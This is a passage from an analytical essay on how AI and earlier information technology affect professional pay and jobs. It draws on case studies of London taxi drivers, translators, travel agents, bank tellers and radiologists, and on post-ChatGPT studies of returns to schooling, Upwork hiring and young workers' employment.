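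Defenders of licensing can reply that satisfaction is a poor measure of a credence good, whose quality customers struggle to judge even after buying it. A homeowner may rate an electrician long before bad wiring causes a fire. Defenders can also point out that deaths among mothers fell by several per cent when American states and cities began to license midwives in the early 20th century, according to D. Mark Anderson and colleagues. Licensing seems most useful where training varies widely and mistakes can be fatal. Those conditions fit much of medicine better than alarm installation, but that doesn't show that today's rules reserve the right tasks for doctors.

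### Professions as rivals

The sociologist Andrew Abbott thought the main threat to a profession usually comes from other professions. In *The System of Professions* (1988), he described them as competing for jurisdiction, his term for control of tasks. The clergy, for instance, once dealt with people's personal troubles. Neurologists and then psychiatrists took over much of this work by treating the troubles as illnesses.

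In Abbott's account, a profession has to defend its claim to a task in the law, in public opinion and in the workplace, and it may succeed in one without the others. The law may reserve a decision for doctors while experienced nurses on a busy ward make it in practice, because they have learned how on the job. A task is hardest to defend when the step from diagnosis to treatment has become routine. Abstract knowledge is the best defence, because it lets a profession redefine old problems and claim new ones.

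Under this theory, a profession whose knowledge spreads to outsiders would be more likely to adapt than to collapse. Its members would give up routine tasks, claim the right to supervise whoever or whatever takes them over, and look for new work. The AMA's policy that physicians should oversee AI fits this prediction well, since it treats AI much as doctors have treated nurses. Rivals would use the same knowledge to claim tasks for themselves, as pharmacists do when they ask for the right to prescribe after a simple test. The profession would probably lose control of its tasks in the workplace first, and the law might take years to follow.

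Carollo and colleagues found that when immigration brought more competitors into an American occupation, the state became more likely to regulate it. If professionals respond to AI as they did to immigrants, cheap expertise could at first lead to more licensing rules.

### How a profession could keep its income

Suppose ten clinicians in a town write 6,000 prescriptions a month, each after a 15-minute visit that costs $60. AI then does most of the work and leaves the clinician three minutes of checking per prescription, which costs $12 at the old hourly rate. Suppose also that the number of prescriptions stays the same and computing costs almost nothing.

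| | Before AI | With AI, fee unchanged | With AI, fee falls to the cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per prescription | $60 | $60 | $12 |
| Clinicians' total hours | 1,500 | 300 | 300 |
| Clinicians' total income | $360,000 | $360,000 | $72,000 |

If the fee doesn't change, the clinicians earn as much as before for a fifth of the work, even though their knowledge is far less scarce. But their licences don't prevent the fee from falling to $12. A licence keeps outsiders from signing prescriptions, but it doesn't stop licence holders from undercutting each other. Because AI saves time, the same ten clinicians can sign far more prescriptions, and two of them could now cover the whole town.

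Something else must therefore keep the fee up. Insurers may pay a fixed amount per visit, however short. The law may require the clinician to examine patients in person, which limits how many she can see. Professionals may also train fewer successors or, as Arrow observed, be reluctant to compete on price.

Each of these protections can weaken. Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, bases doctors' fees partly on how long the work takes, so it could eventually pay less for a three-minute check. An online clinic could hire a few clinicians to sign for a whole state. Legislators could also let pharmacists sign, or even AI, which Utah is piloting. An AI company with millions of patients could come close to Arrow's ideal insurance by compensating those whom its advice fails, a risk that a single doctor could hardly afford.

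Work that the law doesn't reserve for licensed professionals has less protection. The tenant who wants her deposit back can legally write to her landlord without a lawyer, and if she trusts the chatbot's letter, the lawyer's licence doesn't protect the $300 fee. She might still hire the lawyer for reasons of trust and liability if she had $150,000 at stake instead of $1,500.

Evidence can help settle several disagreements among the four views. They differ over history, because earlier information technology made some skilled work cheaper and other skilled work better paid. If cheap answers are already lowering the value of professional knowledge, fees, pay or hiring should have begun to reflect this since ChatGPT's release. Nurses stand to gain a larger role if AI works best alongside a trained person than if it does as well without any professional. A signature protects professionals only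 as long as the law requires a human to sign. If AI takes over the work beginners learn from, experienced professionals could become scarce again, whatever happens to the price of answers.

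## What earlier information technology did to skilled occupations

In 1990, London taxi drivers made their living from a mental map of the city that few other people had and that took years to learn. By 2010, anyone with a smartphone could get directions for free. Technology has also taken over part of what translators, travel agents, bank tellers and radiologists were trained to do. These occupations did not all fare the same, and neither did the accounting clerks and inventory clerks in Autor and Thompson's data.

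| Occupation | Knowledge or skill that became cheap | Technology | When it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| London taxi drivers | Finding the way across London | Satellite navigation, then ride-hailing apps | 2000s; from 2012 |
| Translators | Putting ordinary text into another language | Google Translate, then AI chatbots | From 2006; from 2022 |
| Travel agents | Finding and comparing flights and hotels | Online booking sites | From 1996 |
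| Bank tellers | Counting, paying out and recording cash | Cash machines, then banking by phone | From the 1970s; 2010s |
| Radiologists | Spotting abnormalities in scans | Image-reading AI | From about 2016 |

### London taxi drivers

London taxi drivers have had to pass an examination called the Knowledge since 1865. Candidates learn 320 routes, 6,000 points of interest and the streets within six miles of Charing Cross, according to Transport for London's *TfL sees growth in applications for world-famous Knowledge of London* (2025). Examiners then question them face to face, and Transport for London, which licenses the drivers, warns that they may be asked for a hospital's emergency entrance or a theatre's stage door. The average candidate needed more than five years to qualify in 2020 and about three in 2025, after changes to the process.

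A satnav can supply most of the route knowledge that London taxi drivers memorise for their licensing exam, the Knowledge. But only licensed taxis may pick up people who hail them in the street. Minicabs, which the law calls private hire vehicles, need a different licence. Their drivers don't have to pass the Knowledge, but customers must book them, which for decades meant ringing an office and waiting. When Uber came to London in 2012, booking a minicab became almost as quick as hailing a taxi. The app made this easier licence far more valuable without Parliament deregulating anything.

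The yearly counts in Transport for London's *Licensing information* (2025) help to separate the effect of navigation from the effect of the newcomers:

| Year | Licensed taxi drivers | Licensed private hire drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 2009/10 | 24,914 | 59,191 |
| 2013/14 | 25,538 | 65,656 |
| 2016/17 | 24,487 | 117,712 |
| 2019/20 | 22,337 | 111,766 |
| 2024/25 | 16,676 | 106,468 |

Free directions alone do not seem to have caused the decline of London's taxi trade. Satnavs were already common in the late 2000s, but the number of taxi drivers rose slightly until 2013/14. The number of private hire drivers then grew by 79% in three years, and the number of taxi drivers began to fall, slowly at first. TaxiPoint's *London taxi driver numbers fall further despite rise in new applicants* (2026) puts the number at 15,978 in April 2026, which is 37% below the peak.

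The delay makes sense if the damage was mainly to recruitment. A driver who has already spent years learning the Knowledge loses nothing more by using it, but a 25-year-old deciding whether to start would be risking those years of study. In one week of April 2025, Transport for London issued two new taxi driver licences. Six in ten London taxi drivers are now 56 or over, according to TaxiPoint's *THE TRADE IS RETIRING*.

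Satellite navigation still mattered. About 52,000 more people were driving minicabs in 2016/17 than three years earlier, and few of them could have found their way around London without a satnav. Navigation made them able to do the work, the easier licence made it legal, and the app found them passengers. If any one of the three had been missing, the taxi trade would probably be healthier today.

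The 2020 pandemic and an ageing workforce also caused some of the decline. But minicab drivers went through the same pandemic, and Transport for London's *Taxi driver figures* (2025) shows that between March 2020 and January 2025 the number of taxi drivers fell by 24.5%, while the number of private hire (minicab) drivers fell by 3.3%. A committee of the London Assembly, the city's elected watchdog, blames app-based operators, and also the government and the transport authority for responding to them slowly.

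Taxi fares rose despite the competition. Transport for London sets the maximum taxi fare but doesn't regulate minicab fares. Its *Taxi Fares and Tariffs Update* (2025) shows the minimum taxi fare rising from £2.60 in 2018 to £4.20 in 2025. The daytime rate per mile rose by about a third, slightly faster than prices in general. Transport for London bases its decisions on an index of drivers' costs and average national earnings, according to its *Review of taxi (black cab) fares and tariffs 2025* (2025), so competition took passengers away from taxis without lowering the taxi fare. A profession with regulated fees could lose clients in the same way, without its fees falling.

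Drivers' actual pay is harder to establish, because most are self-employed and the index uses national earnings instead of theirs. American figures are better. Autor and Thompson's *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (2024) reports that between 1980 and 2018 the number of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs grew by 249%, while their hourly pay rose by 16%, compared with 20% in other occupations. After computers took over spelling, the number of proofreaders fell by 60% and their pay rose by 44%. Both cases fit the expertise model, though taxi drivers' pay grew only slightly less than pay in other occupations.

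### AI for drivers who already had a licence

In London, the technology mainly helped outsiders, but an AI system in Yokohama, Japan, helped people who were already taxi drivers. It told them where to cruise for the next passenger rather than how to reach a destination. Experienced drivers learn where to cruise over years and might struggle to explain it. Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, studied 520 drivers who could use the system free of charge in December 2019.

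Kanazawa and colleagues found that the AI cut the time drivers spent looking for passengers by 5%. They compared each driver with himself, allowing for the district, date and hour. Drivers tended to turn the AI on when business was bad, so a simple comparison would have made it look harmful. They took 15.6 minutes on average to find a passenger with it on and 11.7 minutes with it off. Search time fell by 7% for drivers who had been slow to find passengers in the previous two months, but did not fall for the best drivers. The gap between the two groups narrowed by about 14%.

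Drivers spent 58% of their working time searching for passengers, so cutting search time by 7% saves a weaker driver roughly 20 minutes in an eight-hour day. Drivers earn a percentage of the fares they collect, so weaker drivers should earn a little more. The best drivers lost only their lead over the weaker ones. The AI couldn't open the market to new competitors because Japan didn't allow services like Uber at the time. Most taxis in the city also charged the same fares.

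The result might not hold if drivers used the AI more widely. They had it on for only 5% of their searches. If every taxi driver in Yokohama followed the same advice, they would compete for the same passengers, and much of each driver's gain would come from another driver's loss.

### Translators

Google Translate appeared in 2006 and became a phone app in 2010. It now translates about a trillion words a month, according to Colliander (2026), in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*. At 10 cents a word, a plausible price for a human translator, that would cost $100 billion a month. Hardly anyone would have paid that, so most of this text would have gone untranslated. Machine translation has therefore been a huge gain for readers, and only a small part of that gain can have come out of translators' income.

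Llanos-Paredes and Frey, of the University of Oxford, compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010. Where people used Google Translate more, translator employment grew more slowly or fell. Employers in those places also asked less often for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French or German in other jobs. Frey estimates that the country added about 28,000 fewer translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than it otherwise would have.

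Places where people use Google Translate a lot may differ in other ways, such as having more tourists. The researchers tried to account for this by isolating differences in use unrelated to the local job market, and by repeating the analysis where there should have been no effect. Their results are therefore better evidence of cause than a national trend. The figure of 28,000 is less reliable because it comes from adding up differences between places and assuming that places with little use show what would have happened everywhere without Google Translate.

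The early effect was easy to miss. An OECD working paper, *Not lost in translation*, used online job adverts from ten countries to track demand for language professionals from 2015 to 2019. Lightcast's *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals* summarises the result as stability. But demand can look stable even when technology is reducing it, if it would otherwise have grown. Frey points out that US translation industry revenue grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. Prices in general rose by about 18% over that period, so unless the figures already account for inflation, revenue fell by about 6% in real terms.

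The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* finds that translators' share of US employment is almost 20% below its peak and that their typical wages are now consistently below the national average for the first time. These figures cover only employees, and freelancers, who do much of the work, have probably done worse.

Many translators who still have work now do what agencies call post-editing, which means correcting a machine translation instead of translating the original themselves. A Czech translator of television subtitles told the newspaper that one agency had paid $5 per minute of video and cut this to $1.50 when it switched to post-editing. To earn the same per hour, he would have to work more than three times as fast. But a careful post-editor has to read the original and the translation side by side, and a translator in Taiwan said this was two or three times harder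 than translating from scratch. Colliander notes that the errors are also getting harder to find because machine translations now sound so natural.

Translators have become checkers on a large scale, and their rates have fallen, which is a problem for the theory that people will earn a premium for checking AI's work. One reason may be that, as Catalini and his co-authors themselves say, companies won't pay for careful checking unless they bear the cost of mistakes. A bad subtitle rarely costs an agency anything. Buyers also often can't read the original, so they can't tell a careful post-editor from a careless one. The Financial Times reports that experienced translators are refusing the work and less skilled people are taking it. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026), a short paper on freelancers, predicts that better AI will then take over the correcting too. Some companies have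 already stopped paying for it.

Translation in China has changed in a similar way. Language companies there now translate nearly 30% of their work entirely by machine and have people correct the machine's output in about another 40%, according to an industry report quoted in the newspaper article *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026). Chinese translators interviewed for 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026) said written work that once paid 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters now usually pays 150 to 200. Beginners struggle to enter the field because clients now choose translators with years of experience. The low-paid jobs on which beginners used to learn still exist, but many pay only 30 or 40 yuan per thousand characters.

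But one of the four interviewees, who runs a translation company, charged 3,500 yuan a day for interpreting in 2017 and now charges up to 8,000 at medical meetings. Interpreting seems to have kept its price in specialised fields where the material is confidential and speakers interrupt each other. Four interviews are too few to show how common this is, and her company's income is still slightly lower than before the pandemic.

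### Travel agents

Travel agents in the early 1990s had terminals connected to the airlines' reservation systems and the skill to use them, both of which their customers lacked. Expedia and Travelocity opened in 1996, and within a few years customers could compare fares from home. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 124,000 travel agents in 2000 and 74,000 in 2014, a fall of 40%. Their median pay rose from about $25,000 to about $35,000, which only kept pace with inflation.

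Americans were flying more by then, so a fall in travel did not cause the job losses. The extra bookings went through websites. Agents had no licence that could have kept the websites out, and travellers no longer needed an agent to find the cheapest seat on a simple route, which had been a large part of the job. The remaining work was mostly complicated bookings, such as cruises, group tours and trips with many stops. That work may need more expertise, which should have raised pay. But, as with the accounting clerks, average pay may also reflect which agents stayed.

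Many travellers had to start paying travel agents for their knowledge just as it became easier to replace. Booking a flight through an agent had been free for the traveller because the airline paid the agent a commission of about 10%. Delta capped these commissions in 1995, and by 2002 the big US airlines had stopped paying standard commissions. Many agents then began to charge their customers a fee.

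This also makes it hard to say how much of the decline the internet caused. The first commission cap came a year before Expedia opened. Airlines would have wanted to save on commissions even without the internet, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 cut air travel for a while. But airlines could hardly have abolished commissions if they had still needed agents to sell their tickets.

### Bank tellers

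The first American cash machine opened in 1969 and did the task that banks employed tellers to do. Yet the number of tellers in the country rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, when there were also about 400,000 cash machines. Economists who doubt that automation destroys jobs often cite this example.

The economist James Bessen reports in *Toil and Technology* (2015) that cash machines reduced the number of tellers needed to run a typical city branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number in cities rose by 43%. The new branches would nearly offset the smaller staffs, leaving about 93 tellers for every 100 at the start. The remaining tellers spent less time counting notes and more time talking to customers and selling them loans and credit cards.

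Banks opened more branches partly because branches had become cheaper, but also because Congress made it much easier in 1994 to open them in other states. They would have expanded to some extent even without cash machines. The number of tellers also grew more slowly than the workforce as a whole, so tellers made up a shrinking share of workers even while their numbers were rising.

The number of tellers then fell from about 560,000 in 2010 to about 350,000 in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Customers had started to pay bills and deposit cheques on their phones, and banks closed branches that few people visited. Cash machines had taken over one of the teller's tasks, but customers still came to the branch and needed tellers for the rest, whereas phones gave them a reason not to come. An AI tool that writes a doctor's notes is like the cash machine, and a chatbot that makes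 the appointment unnecessary is like the phone.

Tellers' median pay rose from about $24,000 in 2010 to about $39,000 in 2024, an increase of a little over 10% after inflation. The pattern resembles that of the accounting clerks, with fewer workers earning better pay, but wages also rose in many other low-paid American jobs after the pandemic. Tellers still need only a few weeks of training, so their expertise was never very scarce. Banks mostly don't charge customers for tellers' time, so there is no price to compare.

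### Radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". Hinton had helped to invent deep learning, in which software learns to recognise patterns from many examples. He thought it obvious that within five years, or perhaps ten, such software would read scans better than radiologists.

American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before, Deena Mousa reported that year in the magazine Works in Progress. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, or roughly 10% more after inflation. The Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group that uses AI heavily, employed 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to the New York Times. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images.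 He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

One explanation is that reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time on it. If AI halved that time, they would save 18% of their working day, and 22% more work would fill the day again.

That much extra work is quite plausible. American patients had about 93 million CT scans in 2023, 30% more than in 2007, according to a study led by the radiologist Rebecca Smith-Bindman. An ageing population needs more scans, and doctors also order more when results come back faster. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the 2000s, radiologists could read scans much faster, and Mousa reports that the number of scans per insured patient rose by about 60% between 2000 and 2008.

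The law also protects radiologists. US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI tools for radiology by 2025, but nearly all assist a doctor, who still has to sign the report. Insurers pay for a doctor's interpretation. And since 1997, Congress has capped the number of training posts that Medicare supports at most hospitals, so the supply of radiologists can't quickly catch up with demand. Even if AI made scans much easier to read, a nurse or a technician couldn't simply start reading them.

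Most AI tools for reading scans looked for a single problem, such as a bleed in the brain, and many did worse in hospitals whose scanners or patients differed from those in the training data. Because their record up to 2025 comes from helping with part of the reading, we can't use it to predict what would happen if a single, more general system read every scan reliably without a radiologist.

All of these explanations predict more work for radiologists, so we can't tell from radiologists' success which matters most. Their incomes rose with help from the volume of work and from hospitals competing to hire them, not because they could charge more for each scan. Medicare pays doctors a fixed amount per unit of work, and Congress and Medicare's budget rules, not AI, caused this to fall from $35.80 in 2016 to $32.35 in 2025, before adjusting for inflation.

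### What separates gains from losses

The results look roughly like this, with tellers divided into two periods:

| Occupation | Was the cheap knowledge the hard part? | Did demand for the workers grow? | Was entry closed? | Jobs | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London taxi drivers | Yes | No, passengers switched to minicabs | No, an easier licence existed | Down 35% from 2013/14 to 2024/25 | No reliable figures |
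| Translators (US) | Yes, for most texts | No, machines did the extra work | Mostly not | Share of employment down almost 20% from its peak | Now below the national average |
| Travel agents (US) | For simple trips | No, websites took the extra bookings | No | Down 40% from 2000 to 2014 | Level with inflation |
| Bank tellers (US), 1980 to 2010 | No | Yes, banks opened branches | No, but banks chose whom to hire | Up about 10% | Low throughout |
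| Bank tellers (US), since 2010 | No | No, customers used phones | As before | Down more than a third by 2023 | Up a little over 10% by 2024 |
| Radiologists (US) | Yes, but AI only helped with it | Yes, doctors ordered more scans | Yes | Growing | Up roughly 10% from 2015 to 2025 |

Demand for the workers, not just for the service, comes closest to explaining the number of jobs. People translate more text than ever and fly more than they did in 2000, but this growth did not protect the jobs of translators or travel agents. Similarly, a tenant who gets a good letter from a chatbot adds to the demand for legal advice but may never speak to a lawyer.

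Changes in pay are better explained by whether technology took over the hard part of the job. Translators lost the skilled part of their work and now earn less than the average worker. Bank tellers lost the task of counting cash, and their pay held up even as their numbers fell. Radiologists are a poor test of this explanation because reading scans is among the hardest things they do, and AI hasn't taken it over yet.

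Only the radiologists had a firmly closed profession. They also had growing demand and kept their hardest task, so their case can't show how much the licence alone protected them. The taxi drivers' case is more informative because their licence remained as hard to earn as ever but stopped protecting them when passengers accepted drivers with an easier one. For physicians, the nearest equivalent to those drivers would be a nurse practitioner or pharmacist who uses AI and can prescribe independently. On this evidence, physicians have good reason to care about other professions' scope of practice, even if no legislature ever lets software prescribe.

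Five occupations are far too few to measure the effect of each condition, and they aren't a random sample. People remember the tellers and the radiologists because their stories were surprising. Only the studies of American translators and Yokohama taxi drivers had a comparison that could isolate the technology's effect. In the other cases, something else changed at about the same time, such as airline commissions, banking law or the age of the population.

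Technology can take decades to reduce employment in an occupation. Forty years after the first cash machine, automation had done no apparent harm to bank tellers, but more than a third of their jobs disappeared over the next thirteen years. The number of taxi drivers was still rising several years after satnavs became common. ChatGPT has been available for four years, so professions that have not yet lost pay or jobs to AI could still do so.

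## What pay and hiring show since ChatGPT

Bank tellers kept their jobs for about forty years after the first cash machine, so four years of ChatGPT may be too short for whole professions to shrink. Pay could change sooner. If anyone can get the contents of a textbook from a chatbot, employers have less reason to pay extra for people who studied it, so the return to schooling should fall even if nobody loses a job.

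Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, found in American pay data that the return to a year of schooling dropped by about 7% after ChatGPT's release in the occupations most exposed to AI. The return to experience rose for people early in their careers and fell for people late in them.

### Adding up what people and machines know

Suppose two accountants differ only in their education. One has 100 units of codified knowledge, such as tax rules, and the other, who studied for a year longer, has 110 (the numbers are invented). If an AI model gives each of them another 8 units, both have more knowledge to work with, but the second accountant's lead shrinks from 10% to about 9.3%, so the extra year of study is worth less to an employer.

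Levy Yeyati and his co-authors build their model on this arithmetic:

Z = E + M

Here E is the codified knowledge that the worker brings, M is what the machine supplies, and Z is the total. The worker's own share of the total is h = E/Z, which falls as M grows. The return to schooling is

r = λ × θ × h

where λ is the percentage by which a year of school increases the worker's codified knowledge, and θ is the percentage by which output rises when total codified knowledge rises by 1%.

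Suppose M rises from zero to 8% of E, a figure chosen to reproduce the measured fall in the return to schooling, while λ and θ stay the same. Then h falls from 1 to 1/1.08, or about 0.926, and the return to schooling falls by 7.4%, for example from 7.5% a year to 6.9%. This is close to the fall in the pay data, but the match doesn't test the model because nobody has measured M directly.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues model practice-based knowledge separately and assume that it complements codified knowledge, so that more of one makes the other more valuable. For example, a chatbot that knows the standard dose may be most useful to a nurse who can tell that her patient isn't a standard case. People learn fastest from practice in their first years at work, so an extra year of experience should gain the most value then. But some of what people learn at work, such as a lawyer's knack for searching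 a particular database, is tied to the old tools and loses value when the tools change. Later in a career, this loss can outweigh the gain.

Unlike the prediction about schooling, the prediction about early careers depends on the two kinds of knowledge being complements. Both predictions depend on AI supplying mainly codified knowledge. As Autor and Thompson pointed out, AI can also learn skills that nobody has written down, and in some rival models this is its main contribution. If those models are right, experience may not protect workers from competition with AI.

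### Schooling and experience in the pay data

The data come from the Current Population Survey, a monthly US household survey, and run from January 2018 to June 2026. Levy Yeyati and colleagues compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, which includes lawyers, accountants and software developers, with the least exposed quarter, which includes truck drivers and waiters. They took the exposure scores from an index published in 2021, so its creators couldn't have fitted it to events after ChatGPT's release.

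They then measured how the returns to schooling and experience changed in the exposed occupations relative to the others. The results are in log points, each of which is roughly 1% for small changes.

| | Exposed occupations, before | Exposed occupations, after | Change relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to a year of schooling | 7.5 | 6.9 | down 0.55 |
| Return to a year of experience, after 3 years | | | up 0.26 |
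| After 15 years | | | no clear change |
| After 25 years | | | down 0.12 |

In exposed occupations, four extra years of schooling used to go with about 35% higher pay, and now go with about 32%. The 95% range for the estimated fall is about 0.2 to 0.9 log points per year of schooling. In the least exposed occupations, the return to schooling stayed at 1.7 log points.

Up to about 18 years of experience, each additional year adds more to pay than it used to. After that, each year adds less, though the drop is slight at the nineteenth year and doesn't mean that everyone with 18 years of experience took a pay cut. The 18-year figure depends on the shape of the fitted curve. With a more flexible curve, the return to experience after 25 years barely changed, and the clear losses came after 30 to 35 years.

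### How well the schooling result holds up

Several tests support the result. The return to schooling in exposed occupations was not already drifting down before November 2022. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues used only data up to 2021 and treated January 2020 as ChatGPT's release date, they found a change of just 0.02 log points, so the pandemic doesn't seem to produce the same pattern. The return still fell by 0.49 when they left out computer and mathematical occupations, which had large layoffs at the time, and by 0.58 when they let each occupation start with its own returns to schooling and experience.

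Another test is less reassuring. The researchers compared the least exposed quarter of occupations with the next quarter up, where AI should have had little effect, and found a fall of 0.49 log points, almost as large as the main result. They point out that the returns in these two groups were already converging before ChatGPT, and that the return to experience didn't change. Their defence is fair, but the test still shows that a fall this large can have causes other than AI.

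The timing of the fall is also odd. The return to schooling fell by 0.91 log points in the first year after ChatGPT's release, more than the average for the whole period. In the model, the return should keep falling as machines supply more knowledge. Yet AI was weakest in that first year, and the fewest people used it at work. Levy Yeyati and colleagues say the yearly figures are too erratic to show how the technology spread.

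Another problem is that the survey doesn't publish high earners' exact pay. For most of the period before April 2023, it recorded anyone earning more than $2,884.61 a week, or $150,000 a year, as earning exactly that. It then began to replace top earners' pay with their average. This affects 11.5% of workers in exposed occupations but only 0.7% of those in the least exposed ones. The researchers treat these workers as earning at least the ceiling and estimate the rest statistically. When they instead treated the new averages as actual pay, the fall in the return to schooling shrank to 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero.

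They argue that this check is too harsh because it gives all top earners in a given month the same pay, which erases any reward for schooling among them. Applying the old ceiling to every year gave a fall of 0.53, close to the original estimate. This is good evidence that the new recording rule did not create the result. Even so, much of the evidence about schooling comes from people whose actual pay is missing from the data.

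The results also depend on the choice of exposure score. With a score based on how much time a language model could save on each task, the return to schooling fell by 0.42 log points, but the early-career gain from experience almost disappeared. With a score for language modelling alone, the return to schooling fell by only 0.14 log points, which was not statistically significant, while with a score for image generation it fell by 0.70. If chatbots caused the change, one would expect a larger fall with the language score than with the image score. The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory, because occupations that score high on one measure often score high on the other. They also mention a study by Absawy that used the same survey and found a rising reward for education, though it handled top earners differently.

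The study is good evidence that the way employers in exposed occupations reward schooling has changed, but weaker evidence that AI caused the change.

### Why a smaller return need not mean lower pay

The return to schooling measures the pay gap between more and less educated workers, and that gap can shrink even when everyone earns more. Suppose one financial analyst earns $60,000 and a better-educated colleague earns $80,000. If AI makes both more productive and their pay rises to $70,000 and $88,000, the colleague's advantage falls from 33% to 26%, but he earns $8,000 more than before. AI could also lower both salaries without changing the gap. The model of Levy Yeyati and colleagues does not predict whether average pay will rise or fall.

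They estimate that, for an exposed worker with 16 years of schooling and 15 years of experience, pay after ChatGPT was about 3% lower than if it had changed at the same rate as pay in the least exposed occupations. But this compares office workers with truck drivers and waiters, so an office worker could get a raise every year and still count as having lost 3%.

### What predicts who gets hired on Upwork

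Freelancers sell their work one contract at a time, so changes in what clients want should affect them sooner than they affect employees. The Upwork study by Siddiq and Zhang tests the commoditisation theory on 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026.

Siddiq and Zhang sorted the information about each of their 49,610 freelancers into four groups: self-description, credentials (education, past jobs and portfolio), reputation on the site, and hourly rate. They used a language model to turn each freelancer's text into lists of 384 numbers, so they didn't have to decide in advance which degrees or phrases mattered. They then predicted how many contracts each freelancer would get in each quarter.

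Siddiq and Zhang used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit for a prediction among the four groups of information. In an invented example, the average translator gets 10 contracts. A model given only one translator's reputation predicts 14 for her, a model given only her price predicts 12, and a model given both predicts 15. Reputation adds 4 contracts if it comes first and 3 if it comes after price, so its Shapley value is the average, 3.5. Price adds 2 if it comes first and 1 if it comes after reputation, for an average of 1.5. The two values add up to 5, the difference between her prediction and the average translator's 10 contracts. With four groups of information, Siddiq and Zhang had to fit 16 models per quarter to cover every combination.

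They compared the most exposed category, translation, with categories in which AI can do almost nothing:

| Change in the most exposed category relative to unexposed ones | Whole period after ChatGPT | Last four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts per freelancer | down 7.0% | down 9.6% |
| Contribution of self-description, credentials and reputation | down 7.8% | down 10.1% |
| Contribution of price | up 1.1% | up 1.8% |

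Shapley values must add up to the predicted number of contracts, so when contracts fall by 7.0%, the contributions have to fall by about as much in total. The 7.8% is therefore not a measure of how much less clients cared about credentials and reputation. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge this and put more weight on the finding that the contribution of price rose while all the others fell.

Another difficulty is that the model can identify a freelancer's category from a profile that mentions translation. If clients hired fewer translators, the model would predict fewer contracts for profiles like hers, even if the remaining clients cared about her degree as much as ever.

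A second test deals better with this problem because it measures whether freelancers with strong profiles lost their lead over those with weak ones. The lead narrowed by 6.2% more in the most exposed category than in unexposed ones, and by 10.3% more in the last four quarters, when contracts also moved towards cheaper freelancers. One would expect this if clients had come to see freelancers as more interchangeable.

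But when Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the exposure scores at random among the 102 types of work, about a third of the shuffles showed the lead narrowing by at least 6.2%. Only 4.4% showed both a narrowing and a shift to cheaper freelancers as large as the real ones. So the evidence for commoditisation is suggestive, and it depends on the two findings together.

The data have serious gaps. Siddiq and Zhang saw profiles and hourly rates as they stood in March 2026, not as clients had seen them when hiring. Freelancers who had closed their accounts by then are missing, and they may have been hit hardest. The study looks at who gets contracts, so it doesn't show that freelancers with good credentials now charge less or earn less per hour.

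Accounting and law score much lower than translation on the study's exposure scale (0.20 and 0.15, compared with 0.80). If the effect is proportional to exposure, as the study assumes, the 7.8% effect for translation implies about 2% for accounting and 1.5% for law. However, the scale gives software developers only 0.05, which looks badly out of date, so it may also understate how much AI can do for an accountant or a lawyer.

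More recent job posts on the same site suggest that legal work is holding up. According to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, by staff at OpenAI and Upwork, the share of all posts that were for corporate and contract law rose by 0.49 percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The share for immigration and international law rose by 0.41 points, while accounting and bookkeeping fell by 0.16 and content writing by 0.57. The number of legal posts could still have fallen if other posts fell faster.

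### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most striking employment figures are for people who have just started work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. The exposed occupations therefore have 89 young workers for every 110 they would have had if they had kept pace, a shortfall of 19%, up from 15% in July 2025.

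Older workers show no such gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%. The shortfall comes from companies hiring fewer young people, not from young people losing or leaving jobs more often. It is largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Occupations where people mostly use it as an aid show no similar decline.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that recent graduates mostly offer codified knowledge, which AI can supply, while older workers also have knowledge gained through practice. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but this link is no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjust for the share of each occupation's workers who went to college. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on practice, and that link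 holds after the same adjustment. Together with the pay data, this suggests that employers have become less willing to hire people with no experience but pay more for the first few years of experience. Levy Yeyati and colleagues warn that the pay result may partly reflect which young people still get hired.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay growth between occupations more and less exposed to AI, at any age. This may be because employers find it easier to leave a post empty than to cut salaries. Base pay also excludes bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs.

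The researchers don't claim that AI caused the shortfall. Young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations did about 18 percentage points worse than those in the least exposed fifth, but controlling for education halves the gap to 9 points. This could be because something else has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or because AI hurts graduates in particular by supplying what they learned, and the data don't show which.

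The payroll sample may also exaggerate the problem. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 percentage points in this sample but only about 2, and possibly zero, in a large government survey. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that the two sources disagree most about education, health care and public administration. The 19% is therefore a particularly poor guide to what is happening to young nurses and doctors.

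### Denmark, where researchers know who uses AI

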